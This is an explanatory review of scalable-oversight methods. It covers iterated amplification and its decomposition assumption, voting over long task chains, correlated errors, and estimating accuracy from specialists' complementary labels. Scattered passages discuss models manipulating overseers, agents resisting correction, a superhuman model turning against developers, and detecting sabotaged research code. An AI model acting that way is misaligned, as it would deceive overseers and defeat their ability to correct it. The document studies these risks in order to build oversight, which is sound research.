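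Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, examined six arguments that an advanced model trained to imitate people could cause human extinction, including ones by Yudkowsky and Christiano, and concluded that all six are flawed. Even if they are right, their conclusion does not necessarily apply to iterated amplification, because after the first round X imitates a person assisted by earlier copies of X, and faults in those copies can affect what it learns.

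### Christiano's reply

Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was unrealistic but said the proposal did not depend on it. The imitations could make many mistakes, provided they weren't actively working towards something harmful. He suggested two safeguards.

The first is informed oversight, in which a more capable overseer checks an agent's actions for harmful side effects, using information about how the agent reached its decisions. Here the overseer would be the amplified system, which should be more capable than the agent it is training. One way to provide the information would be to train a second model, which shares many of the agent's parameters, to explain the agent's decisions.

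The second safeguard is to make the agent reliable in rare situations as well as on average. Researchers could do this by searching for inputs that make it misbehave, mathematically proving that it won't, or examining its internal workings. Christiano considered both safeguards hard to achieve and said that showing either to be impossible would largely convince him that the approach was doomed.

Comparing the model with people would not be enough to rule out rare failures. Yudkowsky considered a model that gives a harmful message a one-in-a-million chance of appearing. He estimated that about a million comparisons with a real person, each requiring a day of human work, would reduce the odds that such a model was honest by a factor of 2.7, and that about seven million would reduce them by a factor of 1,000. Christiano thought a better mathematical method could need far fewer comparisons, but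 he had become pessimistic about the approach Yudkowsky was criticising, which compares many models' predictions to find the unfaithful ones.

Safeguards would also have to add little overhead. Christiano thought even a tenfold slowdown would make the method almost hopeless, presumably because developers could build faster systems without it.

In *Corrigibility* (2017), Christiano argues that small errors in copying a person's intentions might not matter. A corrigible agent helps people find and correct its mistakes, keeps them informed and leaves them in control. It might misunderstand what its overseer wants, but it would know that the overseer wants such misunderstandings corrected. It would therefore help make its successors more accurate, and errors would tend to shrink from one round to the next. Christiano describes this as a broad basin of attraction, in which agents that start close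 enough to the right intentions move closer over time.

For this to work, X must first learn to be corrigible. Christiano argued that this should be fairly easy, because predicting that people don't want to be misled takes less ability than devising a plan to mislead them. But a model could predict this correctly and still mislead people, so the argument does not show that training would produce the right intentions. Christiano also conceded that even a model that had learned to be corrigible could fail in unfamiliar situations, which is why the proposal needs the second safeguard.

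*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* argues that, in the original conception of corrigibility, errors in corrigibility itself do not correct themselves. Engineers have a chance to improve an agent's other properties only while it accepts correction. The post notes that Christiano's conception differs somewhat because it relies on agents that seek their overseer's approval for each action. Even so, an error that makes an agent resist correction would remove the mechanism meant to fix that error. The 2018 experiment could not test any of this because its models only answered questions about small algorithmic problems.

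## Which hard tasks can be broken into parts people can judge

Iterated amplification assumes that a person coordinating several copies of a model can do at least somewhat better than one copy alone. Otherwise, the model learns nothing by imitating the combination. The 2018 experiment did not test this assumption, because it used tasks that a short program could split.

Christiano and colleagues nevertheless thought the assumption realistic, and explained why with the example of comparing two public transit designs. A model trained on people's opinions of the designs would learn their poor judgement, and training on real outcomes would mean waiting ten years for each example. Instead, the person asks which design is more useful, which costs less, and what could go wrong with each. The person then splits the question about cost into construction, maintenance and non-financial effects, such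 as disruption to the city. To estimate construction costs, copies of the model look for comparable projects, find out what they cost, and work out how the proposed design differs from them.

A person could answer or check many of the questions at the bottom of this list, but the answers depend on one another. The number of passengers affects how many trains the city must buy, and a cheaper route may miss the people who most need the trains. Whoever combines the answers has to notice these connections.

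Christiano and colleagues also drew encouragement from human organisations, which often do much better than individuals despite office politics and conflicting preferences. Copies of a model would have neither problem, since developers train them only to solve the task they are given. But colleagues build up shared knowledge over months, so they can tell when a difficulty in one part calls for a change in another. A copy of the model has only what it learned in training and what the person includes in the subquestion.

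### Summarising a book from its parts

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) tried decomposition on a realistic task, summarising whole books, mainly novels. Their GPT-3 family models could take in only about 1,500 words at a time. A simple program cut each book into sections. The model summarised each section, then summarised groups of those summaries, and continued until one summary covered the whole book. Each summary was usually five to ten times shorter than the text it condensed.

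People wrote example summaries and compared pairs of the model's summaries, and the model was trained on both. They judged each summary only against the text it directly summarised, so nobody had to read the whole book. The researchers estimated that collecting examples for whole books would have cost more than 50 times as much per example.

For the final test, people did read the books, 40 of the most popular published in 2020, and rated summaries of them from 1 to 7. More than 15% of the best model's summaries scored 5 and more than 5% scored 6. Some human summaries got the same scores, but the model's were much worse on average, and many read like a list of events.

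Whole-book summaries also scored lower than the summaries at any single level, because errors accumulated from one level to the next. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand for a dance. The model saw only that passage and wrote that he had asked for "her hand in marriage". Someone judging the summary at the next level would see the marriage proposal in the text being summarised and have no reason to object.

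Splitting the book caused other failures. In a mystery, the importance of an early detail may become clear only at the end. Resentment between two characters may build through dozens of small incidents, each too minor for its chapter's summary, so the theme never reaches the final summary. Wu and colleagues thought that a model that learned how to split the book might avoid some of these failures, but probably not the loss of themes that build gradually. They considered it an open problem which tasks can be decomposed.

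The experiment was in one respect an easy test of amplification's assumption. A single copy of GPT-3 could not read a whole novel, so even a crude split was an improvement. Current models can, so for them splitting the novel would have to work better than reading it whole.

### Judging an argument one step at a time

Factored cognition is the idea that people can solve a complex problem by working on self-contained pieces of it, without seeing the rest. The research organisation Ought (2020) tested whether people could judge arguments this way.

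An expert read a film review and made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert supported the claim with subclaims and short quotations, and a second expert added quotations that undermined them. Each judge saw one step, either the claim with its subclaims or a subclaim with its quotations, and estimated how likely it was to be valid. At least four people judged each step. The method accepted a claim only if every step passed.

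| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55 |
| The claim with quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65 |
| The claim split into subclaims, with quotations | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69 |

These figures overstate how well the method works, because Ought chose the pass marks after seeing the data, separately for each row, to keep false acceptances rare. The split version scored 59% and 55% under two other reasonable settings, compared with 51% for rejecting every claim. The difference between the last two rows is too small to show that subclaims helped.

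Under the weak-link rule, one rejected step is enough to reject a claim, so disagreement between judges can cause many true claims to be rejected. If judges pass each sound step 90% of the time, they accept a true claim with four steps only 66% of the time. Ought's judges disagreed widely, and tended to think claims were true even when they were false.

Some claims were hard to judge from any fragment of the review. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists, supported by quotations in which the reviewer called them "rich kids" and "brats". The full review made it fairly clear that they were adults, but only through scattered hints that would not fit into a short quotation. Judges also failed to notice when an argument lacked a crucial piece of evidence. The opposing expert could reply only with quotations, and no quotation can show that something is missing. Ought suggested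 letting opponents explain their objections, which would bring the method closer to debate.

The book summaries and the film reviews were hard to divide because much of their meaning was spread across the text. Mathematics divides more neatly, but EleutherAI, a research group, found that an early language model made more mistakes on more deeply nested arithmetic expressions, where one wrong step makes the answer wrong. Process reward models score written solutions step by step, but this does not remove the difficulty either, since the weaker ones approved nearly every step on olympiad-level problems.

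### How errors add up, and how checking changes the sum

Suppose an answer depends on 64 independent parts, and each is 99% likely to be right. The chance that all of them are right is 0.99⁶⁴, or about 53%. At 95% per part, it is about 4%.

Checking or repeating each part can improve these odds a great deal:

| What happens to each part | Error rate per part, % | Chance that all 64 are right, % |
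|---|---|---|
| One answer, no check | 1 | 53 |
| A checker finds and corrects nine errors in ten | 0.1 | 94 |
| Majority vote of three independent answers | 0.03 | 98 |
| Voting until one answer leads by two | 0.01 | 99 |

The answer may also tolerate some errors. If it stays right when any two of its 64 parts are wrong, it has a 97% chance of being right without any checking. Unlike a long proof, a comparison of transit designs might tolerate errors in this way, because one poor cost estimate need not change the verdict.

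*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used voting to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks this takes at least 1,048,575 moves. Earlier work had found that leading models nearly always failed beyond five or six disks, which take 31 and 63 moves.

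Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a separate call to a language model, which received only the information needed for that move. They sampled answers until one led every other by k votes. They also discarded badly formatted answers, since a formatting error often accompanies a reasoning error. If each vote is right with probability p, and all the wrong votes go to one alternative (the worst case), the right move wins with probability

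1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

With p = 0.99 and no voting, the system would probably fail within the first hundred or so moves. With k = 3, the formula gives a 34% chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves without an error. With k = 4, the chance rises to 99%, with an average of about four votes per move. The system solved the whole puzzle without a mistake, using fairly small models that had no special training in reasoning.

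This is strong evidence that a long chain of steps does not have to fail. But people worked out how to solve the Towers of Hanoi long ago, and the researchers specified in advance what counted as a step. The voting scheme also counted answers as votes for the same move only if they were identical. Two assessments of a transit design would almost never match word for word, so a model would have to decide whether they agreed.

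### When the parts share a mistake

Voting helps only if the right answer is the most likely one. Suppose the model gets a question right 40% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the other 60%. Voting with k = 4 then picks the right answer only 16% of the time, which makes the wrong answer look more certain than it is.

Even rare shared mistakes limit what voting can do. In the earlier example of 64 parts with a 1% error rate, if half of the errors are slips and half are misconceptions shared by every copy, enough votes will remove the slips. The misconceptions will still affect 0.5% of parts, so the chance that every part is right cannot rise above 73%. Copies of one model are likely to share misconceptions because they have the same weights and training data, and even different models make many of the same mistakes.

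Combining the parts can introduce an error even when each part is right. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) discusses this problem for AI agents that assess whether the next AI system is safe. Suppose three tests each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous system. If the tests are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.1%. If they all rely on the same mistaken assumption, it could be as high as 10%. A person could correctly confirm each test's error rate and still underestimate the overall risk by a factor of 100 by assuming the tests are independent.

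Bowkis and colleagues, including Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of debate, think existing decomposition methods have no good solution to this problem. The subquestion "How are these results related?" may be as hard as the original question. Answering it also requires someone to look at all the results together, which decomposition was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Who decides how to split the task

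In Wu and colleagues' experiment and in the Towers of Hanoi, people decided beforehand how to split the task. *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (2025), a survey of methods that spend more computation on answering a question, says that a fixed split makes a system more predictable and lets designers add checks for known weaknesses. It suits work with an established procedure, such as designing, writing, reviewing and testing a program in that order. But it cannot adapt to unusual cases, where the model has to propose its own subtasks.

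Training a model to break tasks into parts is difficult, because it is hard to tell from the outcome of the whole task which subtask caused it. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) trains one model to split tasks, solve the subtasks and judge whether each has succeeded. Copies of the same model do the work at each level, as in amplification. The model writes its own criteria for success and uses the resulting scores as rewards. Before the model was trained in evaluation, its criteria often did not match actual success, and rewards based on them helped little.

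After training, these rewards made little difference when the subtasks were nearly independent, but they helped when subtasks depended on one another, such as when one needed another's result. Judging the parts therefore seems to matter most on tasks where judges who see only one part are at the greatest disadvantage. However, the model made these judgements itself, so the result is more about how well models can organise their own work than whether people can supervise it.

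In the research note *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators* (November 2026), Yudelson, Oza and colleagues found that debate was little or no better than a single judge at telling sound research code from tampered code. Splitting the investigation among many agents, each looking for one problem, raised AUROC (the chance of ranking a tampered project as more suspicious than a sound one) by about 0.09, but this gain was within noise.

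### Ideas that take longer than a day to understand

In the 2018 exchange with Christiano that MIRI published, Yudkowsky also raised a deeper objection to amplification. Some ideas may be impossible to reach through small pieces of work, no matter how many people contribute or how carefully they check one another.

Yudkowsky imagines copies of an agent that each run for one day. Each copy starts out knowing only arithmetic and can learn algebra by the evening. He asks whether any number of these copies, working one after another, could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that uses second derivatives, which describe how quickly a slope is changing. One copy can leave notes for the next, but the notes are useful only to a reader who understands calculus, and no copy runs long enough to learn it. Explaining calculus by a simple analogy would not enable a copy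 to design anything. Yudkowsky also doubts that people of below-average intelligence who each lived for a day would ever invent the wheel.

The one-day limit comes from the training method, which needs many examples of people answering questions. Developers could not collect enough examples if each took a month. Yudkowsky was less worried about a civilisation of long-lived copies of Christiano, who could learn whatever a problem required.

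The short-lived copies could succeed by following rules that together make up a much more intelligent program, just as a person could carry out a computer's instructions with pencil and paper. But this raises again Yudkowsky's worry about well-meaning workers who don't understand what the whole system is doing. Yudkowsky added that if this program searched for whatever the copies approved of, it would probably learn to manipulate them.

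Christiano agreed that amplification would fail if it introduced a harmful search of this kind, but he expected decomposition to handle problems that seemed to him even harder than inventing Hessian-free optimisation. He said they disagreed about "the decomposability of cognitive work" and proposed settling this with experiments on simple tasks where the two of them expected different results.

Later experiments have not settled whether hard tasks can be broken down this way. The Towers of Hanoi result shows that many limited workers can carry out a very long plan, but not that they could have discovered it. Ought's negative results are also inconclusive, because its arguments had at most two levels, whereas amplification is meant to approximate an enormous tree of people. A method could fail with a handful of people and still work at that scale, but this also makes the assumption hard to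 disprove.

Yudkowsky's agents begin with arithmetic, but a current large language model has learned calculus and much else from its training text before amplification starts. It doesn't have to rediscover existing mathematics one day at a time, and it may find new ideas without any decomposition. The person supervising it, however, may not know the mathematics it uses. If the model proposes a new training method based on that mathematics, the person can still check whether networks trained this way perform better. But if the model uses the same mathematics to argue that the method is safe, the person may need weeks of study before any of the subquestions make sense.

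## Partitioned expertise supervision: learning from specialists who can only rule answers out

A supervisor who would need weeks of study to follow a model's argument could ask a specialist, but some questions draw on several fields, and no single specialist knows enough to answer them. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proposes asking each specialist only to rule out answers in their own field. For example, a cardiologist who can't diagnose a patient may still be able to say that the illness is not cardiovascular. Yin and colleagues' slides for ICLR 2026 give similar examples, in which a financial analyst can say that a company is not in their industry and a software engineer can say that a fault is not in their part of the system.

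A complementary label identifies one wrong option, rather than the right one as an ordinary label does. Ishida, Niu and colleagues (2017) introduced complementary labels in *Learning from Complementary Labels* to make labelling cheaper, because people would no longer have to search a long list for the right class. Yin and colleagues use them for questions where ordinary labels may be scarce or unobtainable. Unlike iterated amplification, which splits up the question, their method splits the candidate answers among specialists.

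### The protocol

Each question has K options, exactly one of which is right, and each option has its own specialist. The developers pick one specialist at random for each question and ask whether that specialist's option is right. A yes gives an ordinary label and a no gives a complementary label.

Suppose a patient's disease could be in the heart, lungs, kidneys or nerves, and it is in the kidneys. If the draw picks the cardiologist, the cardiologist answers no, and the label is "not the heart". If it picks the kidney specialist, the specialist answers yes, which settles the question. With four options, 1,200 questions would produce about 300 yeses and 900 noes.

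The specialists don't need to see the model's answer. The developers compare it with the labels afterwards.

### Estimating accuracy from rejections

Let A be the model's accuracy. A complementary label names an option that a specialist has ruled out, and q is the share of these labels for which the model chose a different option. The model can avoid the ruled-out option and still choose another wrong one, so q is higher than A unless the model is always right.

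When the model answers correctly, it always avoids the ruled-out option. When it answers wrongly, it has chosen one of K − 1 wrong options, and the specialist was equally likely to have ruled out any of them. It therefore hits the ruled-out option with probability 1/(K − 1), which gives

1 − q = (1 − A)/(K − 1)

and, after rearranging,

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

Suppose there are four options and 300 complementary labels, and the model avoids the ruled-out option 270 times, so q is 0.90. The formula gives A = 3 × 0.90 − 2 = 0.70. Only one wrong answer in three chooses the ruled-out option, so 30 such choices imply about 90 wrong answers and 210 right ones.

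The estimate is unbiased, which means that it would be right on average over many samples. But any one sample may be well off, because chance variation in the number of hits also gets multiplied by three. The standard error, the typical size of this chance variation, is

√((A + K − 2)(1 − A)/n)

for n complementary labels, compared with √(A(1 − A)/n) for n ordinary labels. In the example it is 0.052, against 0.026 for 300 ordinary labels. Matching the precision of those 300 ordinary labels would take about 1,157 complementary ones.

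Yin and colleagues also prove limits on the error that hold for any sample size, but these are loose. For 300 labels, they guarantee only that the estimate is within about 24 percentage points of the truth 95% of the time, whereas the standard error suggests about 10 points.

### Why many options make rejections expensive

Each ordinary label is worth 1 + (K − 2)/A complementary labels:

| Number of options | Model 90% accurate | Model 70% accurate | Model 20% accurate |
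|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.2 | 3.9 | 11 |
| 10 | 9.9 | 12.4 | 41 |
| 16 | 16.6 | 21 | 71 |

With 16 options, even a model that is always wrong picks the ruled-out option only once in 15 questions on average. Accuracy from 0% to 100% therefore corresponds to values of q between 93.3% and 100%, so a small chance variation in q produces a large one in A. A small sample can produce a negative accuracy estimate.

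Complementary labels compare even less well with ordinary labels when the model's accuracy is low. If a model is nearly always wrong, nearly every ordinary label reveals a mistake, but a complementary label reveals one only when the model happens to have chosen the ruled-out option.

The method needs the least specialist input when there are few plausible answers and the model usually finds the right one. This is a drawback for scalable oversight, where supervision matters most on difficult questions that the model often gets wrong.

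### Combining the yeses and the noes

The protocol produces both kinds of label, and each kind gives its own estimate of accuracy. Yin and colleagues average the two estimates, weighting each by the inverse of its variance (the square of its standard error), so the more precise estimate gets more weight.

Suppose the 300 yeses from the 1,200 medical questions give an accuracy estimate of 68%, and the 900 noes give 72%. For a model that is about 70% accurate, the standard errors are 2.6 and 3.0 points. The yeses then get a weight of 56% and the noes 44%, so the combined estimate is 69.8%, with a standard error of 2.0 points. Yin and colleagues also derive a maximum-likelihood estimate, the accuracy that makes the observed numbers of hits and misses most probable. In their experiments it gave nearly the same results.

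When specialists are chosen at random, the optimal weight on the yeses is always at least one half. The noes outnumber the yeses by K − 1 to 1, but they never provide more than half of the information about accuracy, and provide much less when there are many options and the model is weak. So the method depends more on specialists who can say yes than its emphasis on ruling answers out suggests.

### Other ways to use the same specialists

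If every option has a specialist, developers could also consult the specialists one by one about a question until one says yes or only one option is left. If they only want to know how accurate one model is, they could ask the specialist for the option the model chose. That specialist's answer shows whether the model was right.

The table shows how many ordinary labels would give the same precision as 1,200 consultations used in each way.

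| How the consultations are used | 4 options, 70% accuracy | 16 options, 20% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One random specialist per question | 533 | 91 |
| One specialist after another until the question is settled | 533 | 142 |
| The specialist for the model's chosen option | 1,200 | 1,200 |

Choosing specialists at random is therefore an inefficient way to score a single model. Unlike asking about the model's own answer, it gives developers labels they can reuse to score any number of models. But fully settled questions are just as reusable and, at these accuracies, require no more labels. Choosing specialists at random makes most sense when each question can go to only one specialist, perhaps because the specialists are busy or work in different organisations.

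### Tests with simulated specialists

Yin and colleagues simulated the specialists in all their experiments. They took questions with known answers and generated the complementary labels by picking wrong options at random. They say collecting truly superhuman tasks would have been too expensive.

The main test used four benchmarks, including MedQA, which contains questions from US medical licensing exams, and MATH, whose competition problems they turned into multiple-choice questions. They tested GPT-4.1-nano on MATH, both with and without written-out reasoning, and GPT-5-nano on the other benchmarks. The combined estimate used 300 ordinary labels, or 120 for GPQA because it is smaller, and K − 1 times as many complementary labels. The table gives average estimates from three runs, with standard errors in brackets.

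| Benchmark | Options | Accuracy on all questions, % | 300 ordinary labels, % | 300 complementary labels, % | Combined, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 78.0 | 78.3 (2.4) | 77.0 (8.0) | 78.0 (1.8) |
| MedQA | 4 | 92.7 | 92.9 (1.5) | 92.7 (2.7) | 91.9 (1.1) |
| GPQA | 4 | 59.5 | 64.2 (4.4) | 59.2 (9.4) | 65.1 (3.3) |
| MATH, direct answer | 5 | 44.2 | 47.6 (2.9) | 48.4 (7.7) | 44.9 (2.4) |
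| MATH, with reasoning | 5 | 83.9 | 84.9 (2.1) | 80.4 (5.0) | 83.9 (1.6) |

The estimates behaved roughly as the formulas predict. Complementary labels alone gave noisy estimates, and adding them to the ordinary labels reduced the standard error by about a quarter. On GPQA the combined estimate was 5.6 points too high, and Yin and colleagues warn that results on such a small set are unstable.

This confirms the arithmetic, which the proof had already established, but it is not evidence that specialists could supply the labels. On most of these questions, the options do not belong to different fields. For example, the options in a competition problem may be five numbers, with no separate expert for each one.

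Two further tests used tasks whose options did correspond to fields. In one, the model had to identify which of 16 industries a company belonged to, using EDINET-Bench, a set of Japanese financial reports. In the other, it sorted medical abstracts into disease categories.

| Task | Ordinary labels only, % | Complementary labels only, % | Combined, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial reports, 496 | 19.4 (7.1) | 10.8 (16.5) | 18.0 (6.5) |
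| Financial reports, 3,269 | 21.7 (2.9) | 26.6 (5.9) | 22.6 (2.6) |
| Medical abstracts | 70.4 (1.0) | 68.8 (1.1) | 69.7 (0.7) |

The standard errors in the first row imply 31 ordinary labels and 465 complementary ones. The 465 complementary labels were much less informative than the 31 ordinary ones, as the formula predicts for 16 options and a model that is right about a fifth of the time. Complementary labels were far more useful on the medical abstracts, where there were fewer categories and the model was more accurate.

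A single person could have done either task. Someone with general business knowledge could probably tell a bank's report from a carmaker's. The tasks therefore simulate the division of expertise, but not the difficulty that is supposed to make it necessary.

### Using the estimate to improve AI agents

Yin and colleagues also used complementary labels to choose between agent designs. An agent design is the instructions and code that determine how a language model is called and how its outputs are combined. They used two existing search programs, ADAS and AFlow, which have a language model propose designs, test each design on validation questions, and use the scores to guide further proposals. The scores normally come from true answers, but here they came from complementary labels. The search changes only the design, not the language model's parameters.

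On GPQA, MATH and the medical abstracts, the designs found this way outperformed seven hand-made baselines. The best ADAS design for medical abstracts listed the key medical principles in the text, then used them to pick a category. AFlow's best design wrote a review of the abstract, generated several answers and selected the most consistent one. None of the baselines came from a search using true answers, so the comparison doesn't show how much performance was lost by using complementary labels instead.

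The scores guiding the search were probably very noisy, because there were only 88 validation questions for GPQA and 120 for each of the other tasks. If each GPQA question had one complementary label, the estimated accuracy of a design that was right 47% of the time would have a standard error of about 12 points. Differences between designs would be less noisy than that, because all the designs are scored against the same labels.

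The researchers ran each search with two versions of the score, the raw share q and the corrected estimate A. The table gives the accuracy of the resulting designs.

| Task | ADAS, raw, % | ADAS, corrected, % | AFlow, raw, % | AFlow, corrected, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 47.2 | 42.4 | 47.2 | 47.2 |
| MATH | 88.1 | 84.2 | 86.5 | 86.8 |
| Medical abstracts | 61.6 | 67.8 | 68.5 | 68.9 |

The correction multiplies both the noise in q and the real differences between designs by K − 1, so both scores always rank designs in the same order on the same labels. Yin and colleagues attribute the differences in results to the larger noise, but the gaps of four to six points for ADAS must have another cause, such as luck in the search or how the program reacts to the size of the numbers it receives. The main comparison with hand-made designs reports the better of the two versions, which gives each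 search program two chances to beat them.

*CLImage* (2023) gives another reason for caution about selecting systems this way. It collected complementary labels for images from human annotators and reported that validating image classifiers with these labels alone made performance significantly worse.

### How far beyond human ability the method reaches

Yin and colleagues describe their method as a way to supervise AI on superhuman tasks, meaning tasks that no single expert can fully verify. This is a weaker sense of "superhuman" than "beyond everyone". The protocol asks each specialist whether their own option is right, and the specialist for the right option must be able to confirm it, so the answer to every question must lie within the experts' joint knowledge.

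A partial exception would arise if nobody could confirm the right option but specialists could rule out all the others. This works only if the list is known to contain the right answer. Even then, the specialists would together know enough to identify it.

Each specialist must also be able to judge an option using only their own field. A cardiologist may be able to rule out heart disease from a scan. But if the symptoms fit both a heart disease and a rare infection, deciding between them requires knowledge of infections too. The more a question depends on combining fields, the less likely each specialist is to give a reliable yes or no alone.

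The software example has the same difficulty. A fault may arise because two components make incompatible assumptions, even though each works as its team intended. Both teams could honestly report that the issue is not on their side, and no team would be responsible for the right answer. If the specialists reject every option, the formula still counts the model's answer as 1/K correct on average, or 25% with four options.

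The multiple-choice format limits the method further. Someone has to write the list of options and make sure it includes the right one, which may be the hardest part of a research problem. A long proof or a plan for a transit system doesn't come with a short list of alternatives that belong to different fields. The method is better suited to diagnosis, classification and fault-finding, where the possible answers are known in advance and only choosing between them is difficult.

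### Biased choices and mistaken specialists

The formula also requires that every wrong option is equally likely to be ruled out. Yin and colleagues say their protocol ensures this, because a computer picks the specialist at random and the specialist cannot choose which option to reject. They warn that asking people for the most plausible wrong option would break the assumption. It does not matter if some options are right much more often than others, because the choice of specialist does not depend on the answer. If the two kinds of label come from different mixtures of subjects, they suggest weighting the results by subject.

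Random choice is harder to maintain outside an experiment. Hospitals refer patients to a cardiologist because their symptoms suggest heart disease, so existing records would mostly contain rejections of plausible options. A model also tends to choose plausible options when it is wrong. Suppose there are four options and a model with 70% accuracy picks the ruled-out one in half of its mistakes, instead of the third expected under random choice. Then q falls from 0.90 to 0.85, and the estimated accuracy falls to 55%. Rejections of obviously wrong options would make the model look better than it is.

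The formulas also assume that every specialist's answer is correct. Mistaken yeses are especially damaging when there are many options, because most specialists are asked about a wrong one. Suppose specialists always recognise the right option but also accept a wrong option 5% of the time. With four options, about 13% of the yeses are mistaken. With 16 options, about 43% are mistaken, and a model with 70% accuracy would score only about 41% against the ordinary labels. Specialists whose fields overlap could cause many such mistakes, since two might claim the same case.

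*CLImage* found that human annotators made mistakes when giving complementary labels and chose some labels more often than others. It identified the mistakes as a critical reason why most training methods did badly. The annotators chose a wrong label from a short list, so yes-or-no questions might remove some of the unevenness. Specialists might also make mistakes less often, but only an experiment with real specialists could show how often.

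### Related work in 2026

Later research has addressed some of these limits, though with image classifiers or simulated answers.

In *Embracing Biased Transition Matrices for Complementary-Label Learning with Many Classes* (2026), Mai, Chiang and colleagues, including Sugiyama, trained image classifiers on complementary labels from a vision-language model, which can read images and text. When the ruled-out class is chosen uniformly from 100 classes, the label "not a truck" leaves the other 99 about equally likely. The researchers instead grouped similar images and gave each group a fixed list of four classes from which the ruled-out class was chosen. If "truck" is on the lists of only a few groups, including one made up mostly of birds, then "not a truck" is also a hint that the image may show a bird.

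Accuracy rose from 6% to 46% on a set with 100 classes and from 4% to 32% on one with 200. This is consistent with the need for random choice in Yin and colleagues' formula, which assumes there is no bias and so gives a distorted estimate if there is an unknown one. In training, a known bias can carry useful information. But the grouping relied on a pretrained network that could already recognise similar images. On a superhuman task, developers would need a model that could already tell which questions were likely to have similar answers.

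Another extension asks about several options at once, which would suit a specialist whose field covers more than one of them. A no then rules out the whole set. Feng, Kaneko and colleagues (2019), in *Learning with Multiple Complementary Labels*, had found that training works better when such a set is treated as a whole than when it is split into separate labels. A yes narrows the answer to the set, which *Recent advances in weakly supervised learning* (2026) describes as a partial label. Su, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Consistent Multiclass Learning from Random Label-Subset Membership Queries*, derived a way to learn from both answers together. Applied to accuracy, their formula becomes

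A = P(yes) − (1 − 1/m) × P(no)

where m is the number of options in the set, and P(yes) and P(no) are how often the model's choice is in the set when the specialist answers yes and no. With four options, sets of two and a model that is right 70% of the time, these are 80% and 20% on average, and the formula gives 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.7.

This formula assumes that each set is drawn at random, but a specialist's options are related. If each set covered one field, such as heart disease, a model that confused one heart disease with another but never chose the wrong organ would get a perfect score, because it would always pick an option from the right field. Su and colleagues tested only simulated answers from randomly drawn sets, and left mistaken answers and uneven choices to future work.

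*CAVA* (2026) handles complementary labels that may be wrong by estimating how useful each labelled example is for training, which requires a small set of correct ordinary labels. Methods that correct for biased labels also commonly estimate the bias from a few examples with known answers, often two to five per class according to Mai and colleagues. Developers would have no such examples for a task where nobody could confirm any answers.

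## Iterated amplification compared with the other protocols

The five protocols ask people for different things and rely on the model to generalise in different ways.

| Protocol | What people supply | What the model must generalise | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy-to-hard generalisation | Correct labels for tasks they can check | Skill at judging or solving, from easy tasks to hard ones | The same standard applies to easy and hard tasks |
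| Weak-to-strong generalisation | Unreliable labels for tasks of any difficulty | The distinction people meant, without their mistakes | The model already represents that distinction and finds their mistakes hard to imitate |
| Debate | Verdicts on arguments or on one disputed claim | Honest play, from judged debates to new questions | Refuting a lie is easier than defending one |
| Iterated amplification | Subquestions, and a way of combining the answers | Answers to the current level of questions, well enough to help with the next | A person with several copies of the model does better than one copy |
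| Partitioned expertise supervision | A yes or no about one candidate answer in their own field | Nothing if the labels only measure accuracy; otherwise, success on labelled cases must carry over to new ones | The list contains the right answer, and each specialist can judge their own option |

### Where the labels for hard tasks come from

Amplification and easy-to-hard generalisation both start with tasks people can handle and work up to tasks they can't. In easy-to-hard generalisation, people supervise only the easy tasks, and an evaluator trained on those tasks scores answers to the harder ones. In amplification, the person (H) and copies of the model (X) produce new answers at every level of difficulty, and X trains on them before helping with the next level.

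The evaluator therefore has to generalise from easy tasks to hard ones in one large step, while X does so in many small ones. X always trains on the kind of question it will have to answer, but mistakes at one level carry over into the labels for the next. The single large step is safer when hard tasks closely resemble easy ones, and the small steps when nearly every label is right.

Neither method shows whether the answers to the hardest questions are correct. In the 2018 experiment, Christiano and colleagues moved X to larger problems once it could predict at least 85% of the amplified system's answers. This test doesn't compare X's answers with the true ones, so it can't detect a systematic mistake in how H combines subanswers. Bowkis and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with training on easier tasks, where developers can't directly measure how well the training carries over to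 a real task they can't evaluate.

If H stopped taking part, amplification would itself depend on easy-to-hard generalisation. H′, the model that imitates H, would have to split hard questions using only what it had learned from how H handled easier ones.

### Copying the supervisor or improving on it

The aim of amplification is to make the supervisor good enough for the model X to copy, whereas in weak-to-strong generalisation the supervisor stays weak and the student has to avoid copying its mistakes. If a trained model disagrees with a tenth of its labels, distillation has partly failed, but in weak-to-strong training the same disagreement may be the desired result.

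*Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, a post about OpenAI's original experiment, calls using the method on tasks nobody can evaluate a "leap of faith". A superhuman model would probably recognise when its developers were taking this leap, and that would be a natural time for the model to turn against them.

In *scalable oversight and weak to strong generalization*, Ansh considers it unclear how developers could become confident that weak-to-strong methods work on models that scheme against them, but doesn't think this is fatal. Ansh proposes a test in which one team builds models that try to undermine a method while another team tries to make the method work anyway. The test may be too harsh on methods that examine a model's internal activations, because the first team could alter those activations in ways a real scheming model probably couldn't. It is unclear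 whether amplification would pass, since copies of the untrustworthy model would supply the subanswers.

The OpenAI post also suggests using decomposition to catch a model lying. Developers would compare the model's direct answer to a question with one assembled from its separate answers to parts of the question. This could expose inconsistencies in a model trained some other way, but it would be much less informative after iterated amplification, because distillation trains the model to make these two answers agree.

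### Debate as one path through the tree

Debate is the protocol most closely related to amplification. Irving and colleagues came up with it while trying to understand amplification better. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) reports that Richard Ngo considers debate a type of iterated amplification, with an adversarial framing that makes problems easier to spot.

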